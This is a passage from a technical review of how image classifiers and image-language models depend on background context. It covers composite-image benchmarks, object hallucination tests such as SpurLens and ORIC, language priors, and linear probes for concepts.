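|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57.2% | about 142 in clear cases | always |
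| Wrong, found but lost | 14.1% | about 54 | 98.7% |
| Wrong, no detection | 28.7% | about 3.5 | 37% |

About a third of the errors were therefore of the "found but lost" kind. In these, the patches moved towards the right label through every layer, and the summary did too until the last layer, where it moved away. The right label usually ranked second. But as the background became less related to the object, most of the additional errors were cases of no detection. The network's final step therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, at least on this way of reading the patches. A classifier trained specifically for the patches might find evidence of the object that the standard last step misses.

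The researchers also tried to recover some lost answers. In the "found but lost" cases, the patches supporting the right label tended to form a tight cluster, while those supporting the wrong one were more scattered. So they swapped the first and second answers whenever their scores were close, their labels weren't too similar, and the patches for the second answer were more tightly grouped. This corrected 4,705 answers and made 456 correct ones wrong, a gain of 5.7 percentage points.

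However, they chose the thresholds on the same pictures, so the gain is probably overstated. With the thresholds unchanged, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the smallest of them, the rule spoiled more right answers than it recovered "found but lost" cases, and it produced a net gain only because it happened to correct other errors. The researchers present the rule as a diagnostic rather than a repair. It shows that some wrong answers contain enough information to correct them.

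We can't assume that a patch's last-layer embedding describes only that patch. In clear successes, about 142 of the 196 patches had the object's label, but the cut-out covered only about a tenth of a typical composite, so most of those patches must have shown background. By the last layer, the embedding of a patch of lawn can have the label of the animal standing on it.

### Surroundings inside the object's features

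Embeddings taken only from an object's region can also contain information about the background. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested this in image retrieval, where a program searches a collection for objects that resemble a given one. A common technique uses embeddings only from the object's region to try to exclude the background. Meivar and Avidan averaged the embeddings over exactly the same region each time and changed only the pixels outside it. If the embeddings described only the object, the result would stay the same.

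Image models find matching objects much less often when the background is removed. Meivar and Avidan took objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and searched about 845,000 others for the nearest match. With the full picture visible, the best of ten networks, Meta's DINOv2, found an object of the right category 88.2% of the time. When everything except the object was painted grey, that fell to 59.3%. The network that depended most on the background fell from 66.3% to 18.5%. A convolutional network was affected too, so the mixing of object and background isn't limited to transformers.

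Object size made the biggest difference. On average, the ten networks kept 80% of their full-picture accuracy on the largest third of objects when the surroundings were removed, but only 20% on the smallest third. A small object covers few patches, and each of those can take in information from a large area of background. The surroundings should also be most useful for recognizing small objects, as with the distant flocks.

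The errors show that a grey surround is itself a kind of setting. Benches matched aeroplanes, frisbees matched cakes, and a third of the mismatched objects matched kites. Kites in COCO usually have plain backgrounds, presumably sky. The region's embedding reflected the plain grey surround, even though the average included no grey patches. This affects any experiment with object-only images, because the blank background around a sheep is typical of other things.

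Meivar and Avidan therefore also pasted objects into random real scenes. Accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with a grey background. So the grey fill doesn't account for the whole effect. But the test may overstate the harm in another way, because the networks had to match the altered images to unaltered photographs, where objects still had their original surroundings. Replacing the setting also removed useful evidence, which explains some of the lost accuracy.

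The result also depends on the task. When the task was to find the same individual object rather than another of its category, DINOv2 kept 98% of its accuracy with the surroundings greyed out, while an older, smaller relative kept 20%. Further training can partly remove the dependence on surroundings. Meivar and Avidan added a small set of adjustable numbers to three of the networks and trained the networks to give a tightly masked picture an embedding like that of a wider view. The network that had kept 28% of its category accuracy then kept 44%, and the other two gained about four points each. All three also got better at finding individual objects in whole photographs.

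### Contrastive image-text models

CLIP learns from captions rather than fixed labels, but this made little difference to how closely it tied the word to the object in ImageNet-OOC1k. Although CLIP named the missing object less often than most other recognisers, its accuracy declined with distance in the same way.

An earlier test, CounterAnimal (Wang et al., 2024), divided photographs of 45 kinds of animal into an easy group and a hard group. The hard group was meant to show the animals against backgrounds where CLIP did worse. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that one version of CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. They doubted that backgrounds were the main reason for the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways, such as the animals' poses.

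To find out, they grouped patches with similar embeddings, stopped CLIP from using one group at a time, and measured how much the match between the picture and the chosen label weakened. They then checked whether the patches that mattered most lay on the animal or outside it. By this measure, the background caused only 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% on hard ones. These errors occurred on about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between easy and hard pictures. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

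These figures probably understate the influence of the setting. Spotted fur supports "jaguar" and "cheetah" about equally, so even weak evidence from the background could decide between them. The measurement attributes an error to whichever contributed more to the score, the animal or the background, so it would attribute this error to the animal even though the background decided the label.

Agarwal and colleagues then built a benchmark called COVAR. They had an image-editing model place 50 examples from each of 33 ImageNet categories against 20 backgrounds, including beaches, kitchens and railway tracks. CLIP's accuracy was on average 24 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others. The background drove 15.6% of the errors, a higher share than in CounterAnimal.

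Shrinking the object lowered scores more than changing the scene did. One version of CLIP scored 52.2% with the new backgrounds and 25.0% when the objects were also smaller, and the background's share of the errors rose to 34%. This fits the retrieval results, where retrieval of small objects depended most on their surroundings.

Bigger or more accurate models didn't necessarily rely less on the background. The best of 18 contrastive models was 65.2% accurate with the new backgrounds and made background-driven errors on about 5.5% of all pictures. The weakest, an early CLIP, was 47.9% accurate and made such errors on 7.3%. A SigLIP 2 model that divides pictures into large patches was more accurate than the early CLIP but made background-driven errors on 16%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that smaller patches help, presumably because fewer of them contain both object and background.

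### What the editing adds

Removing an object without leaving traces is difficult. Xiao and colleagues found that even a plain rectangle leaves a clue, because its size hints at the size of the missing object. A network trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of their background-only images correctly, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. Inpainting avoids the rectangle, but it can cause a worse problem by restoring the association that the experiment is meant to measure. Xiao and colleagues decided against learned inpainting because such a program might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, having learned that insects belong there.

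The ImageNet-OOC1k researchers removed objects with learned inpainting, and a person checked every result. The checker would notice a leftover leg, but might miss a faint shadow or a patch of unusual texture, so the 13.3% for missing objects may include a few cases where traces of the object remained. The general finding doesn't depend on inpainting, since Zhu and colleagues got results well above chance after covering objects with black rectangles, as did Xiao and colleagues after tiling strips of background where the objects had been.

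Pasting causes errors of its own, but they matter less for a comparison across many backgrounds than for a single score. If bad edges make every composite harder by the same amount, they lower accuracy everywhere without changing the slope. Pasting would distort the slope only if distant pairings had worse edges or smaller objects. None of the 18 such properties checked in ImageNet-OOC1k differed much along the scale, and the largest difference could account for about 0.4 of the 14.5 points. Differences in brightness and colour at the edges also had almost no effect.

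The researchers made a larger correction for the objects themselves, because some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others. Once they allowed for this and for differences in placement, size and background, the decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. They couldn't allow for how well each object fits each scene. A whale half as wide as a sofa is out of place, the wrong size and wrongly lit, and any of these could cause an error.

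The image-editing model that redraws backgrounds for COVAR may also slightly alter the object, perhaps its outline or texture. These changes could account for some of the 24-point drop, but COVAR has no control like Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds to measure their effect.

The most serious doubt about ImageNet-OOC1k concerns its distance scale. Suppose the embedding of a composite is roughly the sum of a part from the object, *h*<sub>obj</sub>, and a part from the background, *h*<sub>bg</sub>. The score for "ram" is then

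*z*<sub>ram</sub> = *w*<sub>ram</sub>·*h*<sub>obj</sub> + *w*<sub>ram</sub>·*h*<sub>bg</sub> + *b*<sub>ram</sub>

A background from a photograph of an ox will tend to produce an *h*<sub>bg</sub> that scores highly with the weights for "ox". If the weights for "ram" are similar, the second term is large and the background helps "ram" too; otherwise it helps less. We would therefore expect some of the decline with distance just from the way the researchers defined distance.

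The researchers tested for the simplest form of this problem, in which recognisers decline only because their own weights were used to build the scale. Recognisers from families whose weights were not used still lost 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for those from families whose weights were used. The researchers also built a new scale from three separately trained networks, adding a last layer to each, and found a decline of 12.0 points.

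Accuracy did not decline steadily under other measures of relatedness. When the researchers ranked the same composites by how similar typical photographs of the two objects looked, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it started. Distances between the category names in CLIP's text embeddings, and in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, gave no steady decline either. The phrase "semantic distance" in the study's title is therefore too broad, because the steady decline holds for distance measured by how classifiers separate their labels, not for relatedness in general. The scores for object-only and background-only images don't depend on the choice of distance measure, so they are safer evidence that recognisers use both the object and its setting.

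### People in the same position

Psychology experiments, often using pictures flashed for a fraction of a second, have found that people are also slower and less accurate at naming objects in places where they don't belong. If this doesn't show that people lack a concept of the object, then being affected by the setting doesn't show that a model lacks one either. Comparisons between models and people should therefore look at how strong the effect is and when it occurs.

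Zhu and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between people and image models. They merged ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 127 and asked volunteers who knew the 127 categories to name objects from crops of the object or from pictures with the object blacked out. The volunteers spent about two minutes on each picture.

| Pictures | People | AlexNet trained on pictures of that kind |
|---|---|---|
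| Object only | 81.3% | 75.3% |
| Background only | 18.4% | 41.7% |

They concluded that people rely mainly on the object and that networks rely more on the setting. The figures don't quite support this, because the network that beat people on backgrounds had trained on 289,031 pictures with the object blacked out, and the volunteers had no such practice. Its result shows that a network can learn more from backgrounds than people usually do. The ordinary AlexNet, trained on whole photographs, is more like a typical recogniser. It did poorly on blacked-out pictures with the full list of 1,000 labels, and there is no score for it on the shorter list that the volunteers used. AlexNet is also far behind current recognisers, so the 6-point human lead on objects is out of date.

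For people, the setting seems to help most when the object is small, blurred or visible only briefly. The retrieval results show a similar pattern for size. People and networks may differ more when the view is clear and there is plenty of time. A person then has little trouble recognising a cow on a beach, but ViT-B/16 still mislabelled more than 40% of its composites. That comparison is unfair to the network, because some of the cut-outs are poor and few people could tell apart all of ImageNet's 116 dog breeds. A proper test would give people and recognisers the same composites, with and without a time limit. The ImageNet-OOC1k researchers didn't test people, and they note that nobody has checked whether their distance scale agrees with human judgements of similarity.

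## Image-language models that report absent objects

Unlike a classifier that has to pick a label from its list, an image-language model can answer no when asked whether a picture contains a sheep. Reporting an object that isn't there is called object hallucination, whatever the cause. The model might wrongly report a sheep because the picture shows a hillside, because a cow in it looks a bit like a sheep, or because of something the language model learned from text before it was connected to any pictures.

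The first standard measure was CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 for programs that write captions. It gives the share of objects named in a caption that are not among those people have marked in the picture. POPE, from 2023, uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a truck in the image?" Half of its questions are about objects in the picture and half about absent ones, including some that often accompany what the picture shows. Neither measure separates the four cases of object and setting.

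### Searching for the cue

Filling in the four cases requires knowing which part of the setting matters for each object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for that part. For each object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear in pictures with it, such as a pasture for sheep. GPT-4 then answers questions about its suggestions, and the program drops any that are part of the object, easily mistaken for it or almost always found with it.

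Next, an object detector called OWLv2, which can search for any named object, scores every photograph for each remaining cue. The researchers take the 100 photographs with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest (50 of each for ImageNet), and ask an image-language model in three wordings whether each one contains the object. They run this test once on photographs that contain the object and once on photographs that don't. For each object and each test, they keep the cue that made the largest difference to the share of yes answers.

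People who checked a sample of the photographs agreed with the detector about the cue in 93% of cases on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. When the researchers replaced the detector's judgements with human ones for 20 object-cue pairs, the gaps in recognition hardly changed.

The table gives the share of yes answers on COCO, averaged over its categories.

| Model | Object with cue | Object without cue | Cue without object | Neither |
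|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models miss more objects when the cue is absent and report more absent objects when it is present. The newest model is Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, and the researchers used its small version, which has nine billion parameters. The table therefore doesn't show the error rates of the largest current models.

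Qwen3.5's answers depend on both the object and the cue, but far more on the object. When its percentages are converted to odds, the cue multiplies the odds of a yes by about 5 if the object is present and by about 24 if it is absent. The object multiplies the odds by more than 400 if the cue is present and by about 2,000 if it is absent. Qwen3.5 is therefore unlike the invented tagger, which gave a field three times the weight of a woolly animal.

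A model can have a low average error rate and still make most of its errors in one kind of scene. Suppose 5% of the photographs without sheep show hillsides. At its average rates, Qwen3.5 would report sheep in only about 0.6% of all the photographs without sheep, but more than half of those false reports would be for hillsides.

The results for sheep fit the earlier Azure example. Pasture was the most influential cue for recognising sheep in four of the five models, with gaps of 9 to 15 percentage points. The most influential cue for reporting absent sheep was a hill in three models, a shepherd in one and a dog in the fifth, with gaps of about 5 to 9 points. Giraffes and zebras had recognition gaps of 3 points or less in every model, perhaps because their markings are so distinctive.

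### The problem with choosing the strongest cue

These gaps are inflated because the researchers tried many cues for each object, kept the one with the largest gap, and measured that gap on the same photographs they used to choose the cue. Even if no cue had any effect, two groups of 100 photographs would usually differ a little by chance, and the largest of many such differences could look impressive.

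Hosseini and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by sorting the photographs at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap in recognition. On COCO, random sorting gave Qwen2-VL a gap of 8.7 points, compared with 15.2 from the chosen cues. For GPT-4o-mini, the gaps were 10.6 and 20.4 points. In all four models tested this way, chance produced more than half of the COCO gap. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet categories with strong cues, chance produced 5.3 of Qwen2-VL's 5.9 points.

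The random baseline doesn't cover Qwen3.5, so we don't know how much of that model's 10.5-point gap is due to chance. It also doesn't cover hallucination for any model. Even where it applies, it may underestimate chance gaps, since an object can have more than 16 candidate cues and trying more cues produces larger gaps by chance. It would have been better to choose each cue using half of the photographs and measure its effect on the other half.

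Some of the evidence doesn't involve choosing the strongest cue. HardImageNet already included a ranking of its photographs by how many typical cues they contain, made by earlier researchers with human help. If the setting had no effect, a ranking fixed in advance would give an average gap of about zero, but the gaps in the four models were 5.8 to 12.1 points.

To test how often models report absent objects, the researchers used an existing collection of pictures that show the usual cues for 100 ImageNet categories but not the objects themselves. Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in 9.5% of these pictures and in 1.1% of randomly chosen ones. GPT-4o-mini's rates were 3.2% and 0.3%. The setting appears to cause both kinds of error, although the gaps in the table aren't exact measures of its effect.

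### Other things that change with the cue

Photographs with and without a cue can also differ in how clearly they show the object. The most influential cue for recognising a dog was usually a collar, and for a refrigerator it was a magnet. A collar is visible only if the dog is fairly close and facing the right way, and a magnet only if the front of the refrigerator is in view. GPT-4o-mini's recognition of computer keyboards differed by 67 points between photographs with and without a wrist rest, probably because photographs with a visible wrist rest show the keyboard in the foreground. Some of the recognition gap therefore comes from the view of the object rather than its setting. Pasting the same object into different scenes avoids this problem but adds the editing errors already described.

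Some of the yes answers counted as reports of absent objects come from disagreement over what a word covers. In the COCO test for "sandwich", the presence of mustard raised the rate of yes answers by more than 65 points in both Llama and LLaVA. All the pictures came from COCO's food group, and those with mustard but no labelled sandwich presumably show a lot of hot dogs. A model that calls a hot dog a sandwich is using the word broadly, not reporting an object that isn't there. Similarly, the presence of a vase raised LLaVA's rate for "potted plant" by 83 points.

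COCO's labels also leave out some objects that are in the images, so the researchers dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from the test of absent objects. Other categories may have the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, an annotator could easily miss small sheep on a distant hill.

One smaller test avoids the choice of cue by using the same two backgrounds throughout. Its pictures come from Waterbirds, a set of composites in which cut-out birds are pasted onto land or water. The researchers gave three models a definition of "waterbird" that listed the species it covers, and asked whether each picture contained one. Qwen missed 5% of the waterbirds on water and 19% of those on land. It mistook 4% of the landbirds on land for waterbirds, and 36% of those on water. However, the pictures are artificial, and "waterbird", unlike most animal names such as "sheep", hints at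 a setting.

The errors also occur outside yes/no questions. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent object for 8.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without it. The request didn't mention the object, so a suggestive question can't have caused these errors.

### Deleting the object's patches

Hosseini and colleagues also tested image-language models on pictures with the object removed. These models divide a picture into patches, much like the vision transformers described earlier. The researchers removed every patch that overlapped the object before the vision network processed the picture, so the network received neither the object nor a black shape in its place. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of pictures with the strongest cue and 15.1% of those without it. LLaVA's figures were 40.0% and 16.4%.

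These rates are several times higher than in ordinary photographs without the object, but harder to interpret because the surroundings of a deleted object often contain direct evidence of it. For Qwen2-VL, the strongest cue to a deleted motorcycle was a helmet, which raised the rate by about 67 points. A person in a helmet, leaning forward with nothing underneath them, is good evidence that a motorcycle was there. One of the objects in HardImageNet is the space bar of a keyboard, and the rest of the keyboard remains after the space bar is deleted.

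The gap left by the missing patches might also be a clue, because the remaining patches still carry their positions and so the outline of the gap is in principle available to the network. Qwen2-VL reported nothing wrong with a sample picture that had patches removed, though it did report a floating animal silhouette when the same area was black.

For deleted sheep, the top cues were barns and hills, with gaps of about 9 to 11 points. These gaps seem closer to a real effect of the setting, since you can't tell from a barn or a hill whether a particular sheep was in the picture.

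### Asking the question differently

The researchers tried five ways of changing the question to see whether a model can be told to rely less on the setting. The results below are for Qwen2-VL, with recognition measured on HardImageNet and false reports on the existing collection of ImageNet cues.

| Method | Object with cue | Object without cue | Cue without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 98.1% | 91.9% | 9.5% |
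| Majority of three wordings | 98.5% | 92.4% | 8.6% |
| Describe the picture first | 95.2% | 82.3% | 4.0% |
| Warning about misleading backgrounds | 97.5% | 89.3% | 16.4% |
| Warning with a list of possible cues | 96.5% | 85.9% | 5.5% |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 97.0% | 88.9% | 4.8% |

Asking for a description first more than halved the false reports, but the model also missed more than twice as many objects that appeared without their cues. The general warning made false reports more common in all three models tested, raising the rate in LLaVA from 12.5% to 24.6%. This may be partly because the warning also included instructions to look for details that confirm the object's presence and not to ignore real objects.

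Most of these changes seem to affect how often a model answers yes, without making it much better at telling the object from the setting. In the invented tagger, this would be like changing the constant *b* but not the weights for wool and field. Majority voting did improve all the figures in the table, but only slightly.

The researchers concluded that the problem begins in the vision network, before the language model. To test this, they averaged Qwen2-VL's patch embeddings for each picture and trained a simple classifier to recognise each of the 15 HardImageNet categories. The average gap in recognition was about 6 points, close to the 5.9 for the whole model. This evidence has two weaknesses, although it looks strong.

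First, the match holds only on average. In the set-up that the researchers compared category by category, the classifier's average gap was 8.2 points, but its gaps in individual categories had a correlation of only 0.25 with the whole model's. If the language model simply passed on the vision network's errors, the same categories should have large gaps in both the classifier and the whole model.

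The other weakness is that the classifier was trained on photographs in which the object usually appeared with its cue. It could therefore learn to use the cue even if the embeddings represented object and cue separately, as happened with the invented tagger. Averaging all the patches also puts the background into every embedding. The experiment shows that a classifier trained in the ordinary way on these embeddings will depend on the setting, but not that the vision network can't distinguish an object from its setting.

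### The same picture with a different question

Another way to test the effect of the setting is to keep the picture and change the object in the question. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from POPE, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, and replaced the object in each by hand without changing the right answer. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with a question about a vehicle, which was also in the picture but less expected there. For a picture of a cow in the countryside, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, neither of which was in the picture.

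Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. Random guessing would score about 50. Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for yes and one for no. The F1 score for yes combines how often the model is right when it answers yes with how often it answers yes when yes is correct, and the score for no works the same way.

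Visual difficulty could still explain the difference, although the researchers argue that it can't because the pictures are identical. The questions ask about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be much smaller than the bat, or half hidden. The questions were also few and hand-picked. With 50 of them, a score of 60 is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

The full test has 1,000 COCO photographs and 2,000 questions that a program selected. For questions whose answer is yes, the program gives GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, without the picture, and keeps the smaller objects that GPT-5 doesn't predict will be there. For questions whose answer is no, it finds the most similar photograph in the collection, uses CLIP to score how well each object missing from the first photograph matches the second, and keeps the objects with the highest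 scores. For example, the program might ask about an oven in a kitchen without one because a similar kitchen seems to have one.

GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this test, compared with 88.6 on POPE. It missed about 29% of the objects that were present and reported about 13% of those that weren't. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored highest of the 18 image-language models, at 79.6. Some of the others hardly recognised anything. Fuyu-8B answered yes to 99% of the questions, and a version of Llama 3.2 answered no to all of them, as it did on POPE. The researchers attribute the Llama result to safety training, and the instruction-trained version behaved quite normally in SpurLens. A model's score therefore depends a lot on the version tested and on how it handles the question.

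Two object detectors, including OWLv2, scored about 72. This raises a slight concern about SpurLens, which uses OWLv2 to find its cues, because a detector that relies on the setting may also detect a pasture in an image that shows only sheep. The human checks suggest that this didn't happen often enough to change the recognition gaps much.

### Setting, likeness and hard questions

The cow picture shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of the setting. If a model reports a sheep, the cause may be the countryside, or it may be that cows look like sheep, as both are four-legged farm animals of roughly the same shape. The picture doesn't show which explanation is right. The choice of questions in ORIC doesn't either, because CLIP may give an absent object a high score for either reason.

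To test whether false reports of sheep come from the setting or from another animal's likeness to a sheep, a model could be asked whether there is a sheep in each of four pictures: a cow in a field, a cow in a kitchen, an empty field and an empty kitchen. If the setting causes the errors, the model should report sheep in the empty field but not in the kitchen with the cow, and if likeness causes them, it should do the opposite. If false reports are common only when the cow stands in a field, the two work together, with the field leading the model to take an animal it is unsure about for a sheep. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hosseini and colleagues ran this test.

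SpurLens comes a little closer on COCO because it takes the pictures without sheep from the other animal categories. Pictures with and without a hill therefore both tend to show animals, so the presence of an animal can't explain the difference between them. But the kind of animal could, since the pictures with hills tend to show cows and horses, while those without include many cats on sofas. Where the strongest cue for a false "sheep" was a dog, the dog may have been herding sheep outside the frame, or the model may have misidentified it as a sheep. Agarwal and colleagues found that confusion between similar animals caused most of CLIP's errors in their study, so resemblance between animals is a serious alternative explanation.

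The way the questions were selected explains another part of the result. The ORIC program selects questions that are likely to fool a model. It uses CLIP to choose the absent objects, and many of the models it tests contain a vision network much like CLIP. When the researchers chose objects at random instead, GPT-5 reported 3.9% of the absent ones, compared with 15.6% of those chosen using CLIP. It missed 18.5% of the present objects when they were chosen at random and 28.1% when they were chosen using the language model. The random figures are a better guide to ordinary use, and their difference from the other figures shows how much worse a model does on questions that go against expectation.

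Size also contributes to the missed objects. Only 14% of the objects in the full ORIC test are large, compared with 37% in POPE. But even among large objects, GPT-5 found 84% in ORIC and 94% in POPE. Among small objects, it found 68% in ORIC and 78% in POPE. So size can't account for the whole drop, although objects of similar size could still differ in how blurred or hidden they are.

Wrong labels seem less important, since people who checked 300 of the questions found errors in 2%. However, they rated only 169 of the 300 as strongly at odds with expectation, and nearly all the rest as borderline. The researchers don't report how well people answer the same questions, so it isn't clear how far a score of 78.6 is below human performance.

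### Training on 600 questions

A small amount of training improved the model's score more than prompting, which had little effect. Li and colleagues used their program to make 600 questions from other COCO photographs and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on them by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, with its reasoning, and was rewarded for those that were correct and in the right format. Its score on the full test rose from 79.6 to 82.8, whereas asking the untrained model to reason step by step had slightly lowered the score.

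Most of the improvement was in rejecting absent objects. The model correctly answered no to 89.8% of the questions about them, up from 84.7%. It also found slightly more of the objects that were present, 75.9%, up from 74.6%. The training therefore didn't just make the model more reluctant to answer yes, as some of the prompts did.

A model could also improve on these questions by learning another shortcut based on the setting. The expected object is usually absent and the unexpected one is usually present, so the model could learn to answer the opposite of what the scene suggests. It would then do badly on ordinary pictures, where baseball fields often do have bats.

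The results on other tests count against this, at least as a full explanation. The trained model improved from 87.5 to 90.5 on 200 questions from AMBER, a benchmark about objects, their properties and their relations, and scored about the same as before on 200 questions about illusions and figures. But the researchers don't give its score after training on POPE, which would have been the obvious test for the opposite bias. Separate results for all four cases would also help, since the new questions mainly cover the two unusual ones.

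### Objects without a scene

Both studies keep the scene and look for errors, whereas *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (March 2026) also tests objects with the scene removed. It uses 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of place, such as kitchens, bedrooms and coasts. The model sees each object in its full photograph and on a plain grey background, and each time has to choose the object's name from eight options.

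LLaVA did better without the scene (71% against 62%), while InternVL did worse. The background may have made the object harder for LLaVA to recognise, or the question about the full photograph may have been ambiguous. The model was asked to identify the object category in the image, and a photograph of a bedroom contains many objects. The seven wrong options were typical of the other seven places, but some, such as a lamp from the living-room list, could also be in the bedroom, so LLaVA might have named a real object that wasn't the intended one. On the grey background there was only one object, and the model was told that it had been cut out.

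The test's design also explains part of InternVL's higher score with the scene. If the picture shows a kitchen and only one of the eight options is typical of kitchens, a model can choose correctly without finding the object. Both models recognised the type of place in at least 96% of the full photographs. The two results therefore show that removing the scene affects models differently, but not how much an ordinary background helps or harms recognition.

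The study's other results are more informative because they show how much of a scene a model infers from one object. Shown only the object on a grey background, LLaVA identified the right kind of place from among eight 58.6% of the time, and InternVL did so 53.4% of the time. If any place where the object occurs counts as correct, both were right about 85% of the time. Both models did better when the object was common in that kind of place and rare elsewhere.

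LLaVA also named the right place for 41.8% of the objects it had misidentified, and InternVL for 31.0%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So a model can associate what it sees with a place without naming the object correctly. The shape of a tap may be enough to suggest a bathroom or a kitchen even if the model calls the tap something else.

The researchers also compared the embeddings of the object's patches with and without the scene as they passed through the language model. The models were more likely to name the object correctly when these embeddings changed less, even after allowing for the object's size. This fits the earlier retrieval results, in which a region's embedding included information from its surroundings. The correlation doesn't show that the change causes the errors, since an object that is easy to recognise might also have a more stable embedding.

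### What the language model can add

An image-language model can connect sheep with hillsides in at least two ways. The vision network may have learned from captioned photographs to give a green hillside an embedding similar to that of a hillside with sheep. The likelihood-ratio account predicts this visual association for any recogniser trained on such pictures. Alternatively, the vision network may register only a hillside, and the language model may add the sheep because its training text mentions sheep on hills so often. Expectations that come from text rather than from the picture are called a language prior.

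The single-object study shows that text alone is enough to learn such associations. The researchers gave Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, only the name of an object and asked what kind of place it came from. In 79% of cases, the version of Vicuna trained only on text chose a place where the object occurs. The language model behind InternVL did so in 94% of cases, more often than InternVL did when given a picture of the object. LLaVA did so in 85% of cases when given the picture, more often than Vicuna did with the name, so the picture seems to have helped LLaVA.

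Blank images isolate the influence of language more directly. Hosseini and colleagues showed the models completely black images and asked whether they contained COCO objects. Qwen2-VL answered yes 5.5% of the time, Llama 4.0% and LLaVA never. A black image has no hillside, so a visual association between hillsides and sheep can't produce these answers. They must come from the question and what the model has learned about answering such questions, which could include a language prior about particular objects or just a general tendency to agree. In a similar test with ImageNet objects, taking the majority answer to three wordings of the question eliminated the false reports on black images, so those reports depended heavily on the wording.

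LLaVA never reported anything in a black image, but it reported absent objects in 21.8% of COCO pictures with the strongest cue. A general tendency to answer yes therefore can't be the main cause of its errors, and something in those pictures must have led to them. The vision network may have confused the setting with the object, or it may have registered the setting correctly and the language model then inferred the object from it. Black images can't test the second explanation, because they show no setting from which the language model could infer an object.

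One could test whether the error comes from the language model or the vision network by giving the language model alone a written description of an empty hillside, with no mention of animals, and asking whether there is a sheep in the picture. If it answered yes about as often as the full model does when shown a photograph of the hillside, the language model would be enough to explain the error. If it answered no and the full model answered yes, the vision network would be the more likely source. One could also connect the same vision network to different language models and see whether the errors change. The classifier trained on Qwen2-VL's embeddings is a step toward this test, but it can't settle the question because it learned for itself which objects and scenes usually go together.

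Whether a false "sheep" comes from a visual association or a language prior affects what it shows about the model's grasp of the word. A visual association would suggest that the vision network has not fully separated the animal from the grass. A language prior could produce the same error even if the vision network separated them perfectly and the language model could define a sheep correctly. Training on more photographs of empty hillsides might correct a visual association, but a language prior needs training that rewards the model for answering from the picture when the two conflict.

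## Looking for the object inside the network

A recogniser that tags an empty hillside "sheep" may still represent the animal and the grass separately inside the network, as the invented tagger did with its wool number. Wrong answers alone can't show whether it does, so researchers also examine the embeddings. They need to know exactly what to look for, because many numbers inside a network will be higher for typical pictures of sheep than for pictures of kitchens.

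### What would count as an encoding of "sheep"

An internal variable can be the output of a single neuron or a weighted sum of many. To track sheep, it must be active for a sheep in any setting and inactive, or nearly so, for an empty field. To encode "sheep", it must also affect the output when the rest of the network is left alone. Raising it must make the answer "sheep" more likely, and lowering it must make that answer less likely.

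A variable can meet one of these conditions without having anything to do with sheep. A variable that is always active is active for every sheep, and one that is never active is inactive for every empty field. The invented tagger's field number only records grass, yet it affects the output more than the wool number does.

The wool number meets all three conditions, but an experimenter could easily miss its effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 moves the tagger's *p* from 0.73 to 0.88 in a field and from 0.12 to 0.27 indoors. With a threshold of 0.5, the printed tag doesn't change in either setting. Experimenters who change internal variables therefore have to look at scores as well as final answers.

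### Linear probes and concept vectors

One way to look for such a variable is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a network's embedding *h* and computes a score:

*s* = *v*·*h* + *c*

The researchers leave the network unchanged and adjust only the weights *v* and the constant *c*, using pictures that people have labelled "sheep" or "not sheep". If the probe then labels new pictures correctly, the embeddings contain enough information to label them with a weighted sum. The tagger's last step has the same form and determines its answers, but the probe is added from outside and doesn't affect them. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but the network may never use it.

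In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues turned probes into a method for explaining classifiers. They called the list of weights *v* a concept activation vector, because moving an embedding in the direction it gives raises the embedding's score for the concept. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" label, researchers train a vector for stripes, calculate for each zebra picture whether a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score, and report the share of pictures for which it would. This begins to test the effect on the output, provided the vector really represents stripes.

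The invented tagger's two numbers, for wool and field, show how a probe's vector can fail to separate sheep from fields. Suppose someone trains a probe for "sheep" using only pictures of sheep in fields, (1, 1), and pictures with neither, (0, 0). The two numbers are equal in every training picture, so if both weights start at zero, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training might end with *v* = (4, 4) and *c* = −4. A sheep in a field then scores 4, or 98%, and a picture with neither scores −4, or 2%. But a sheep without a field and a field without a sheep both score 4 − 4 = 0, or 50%.

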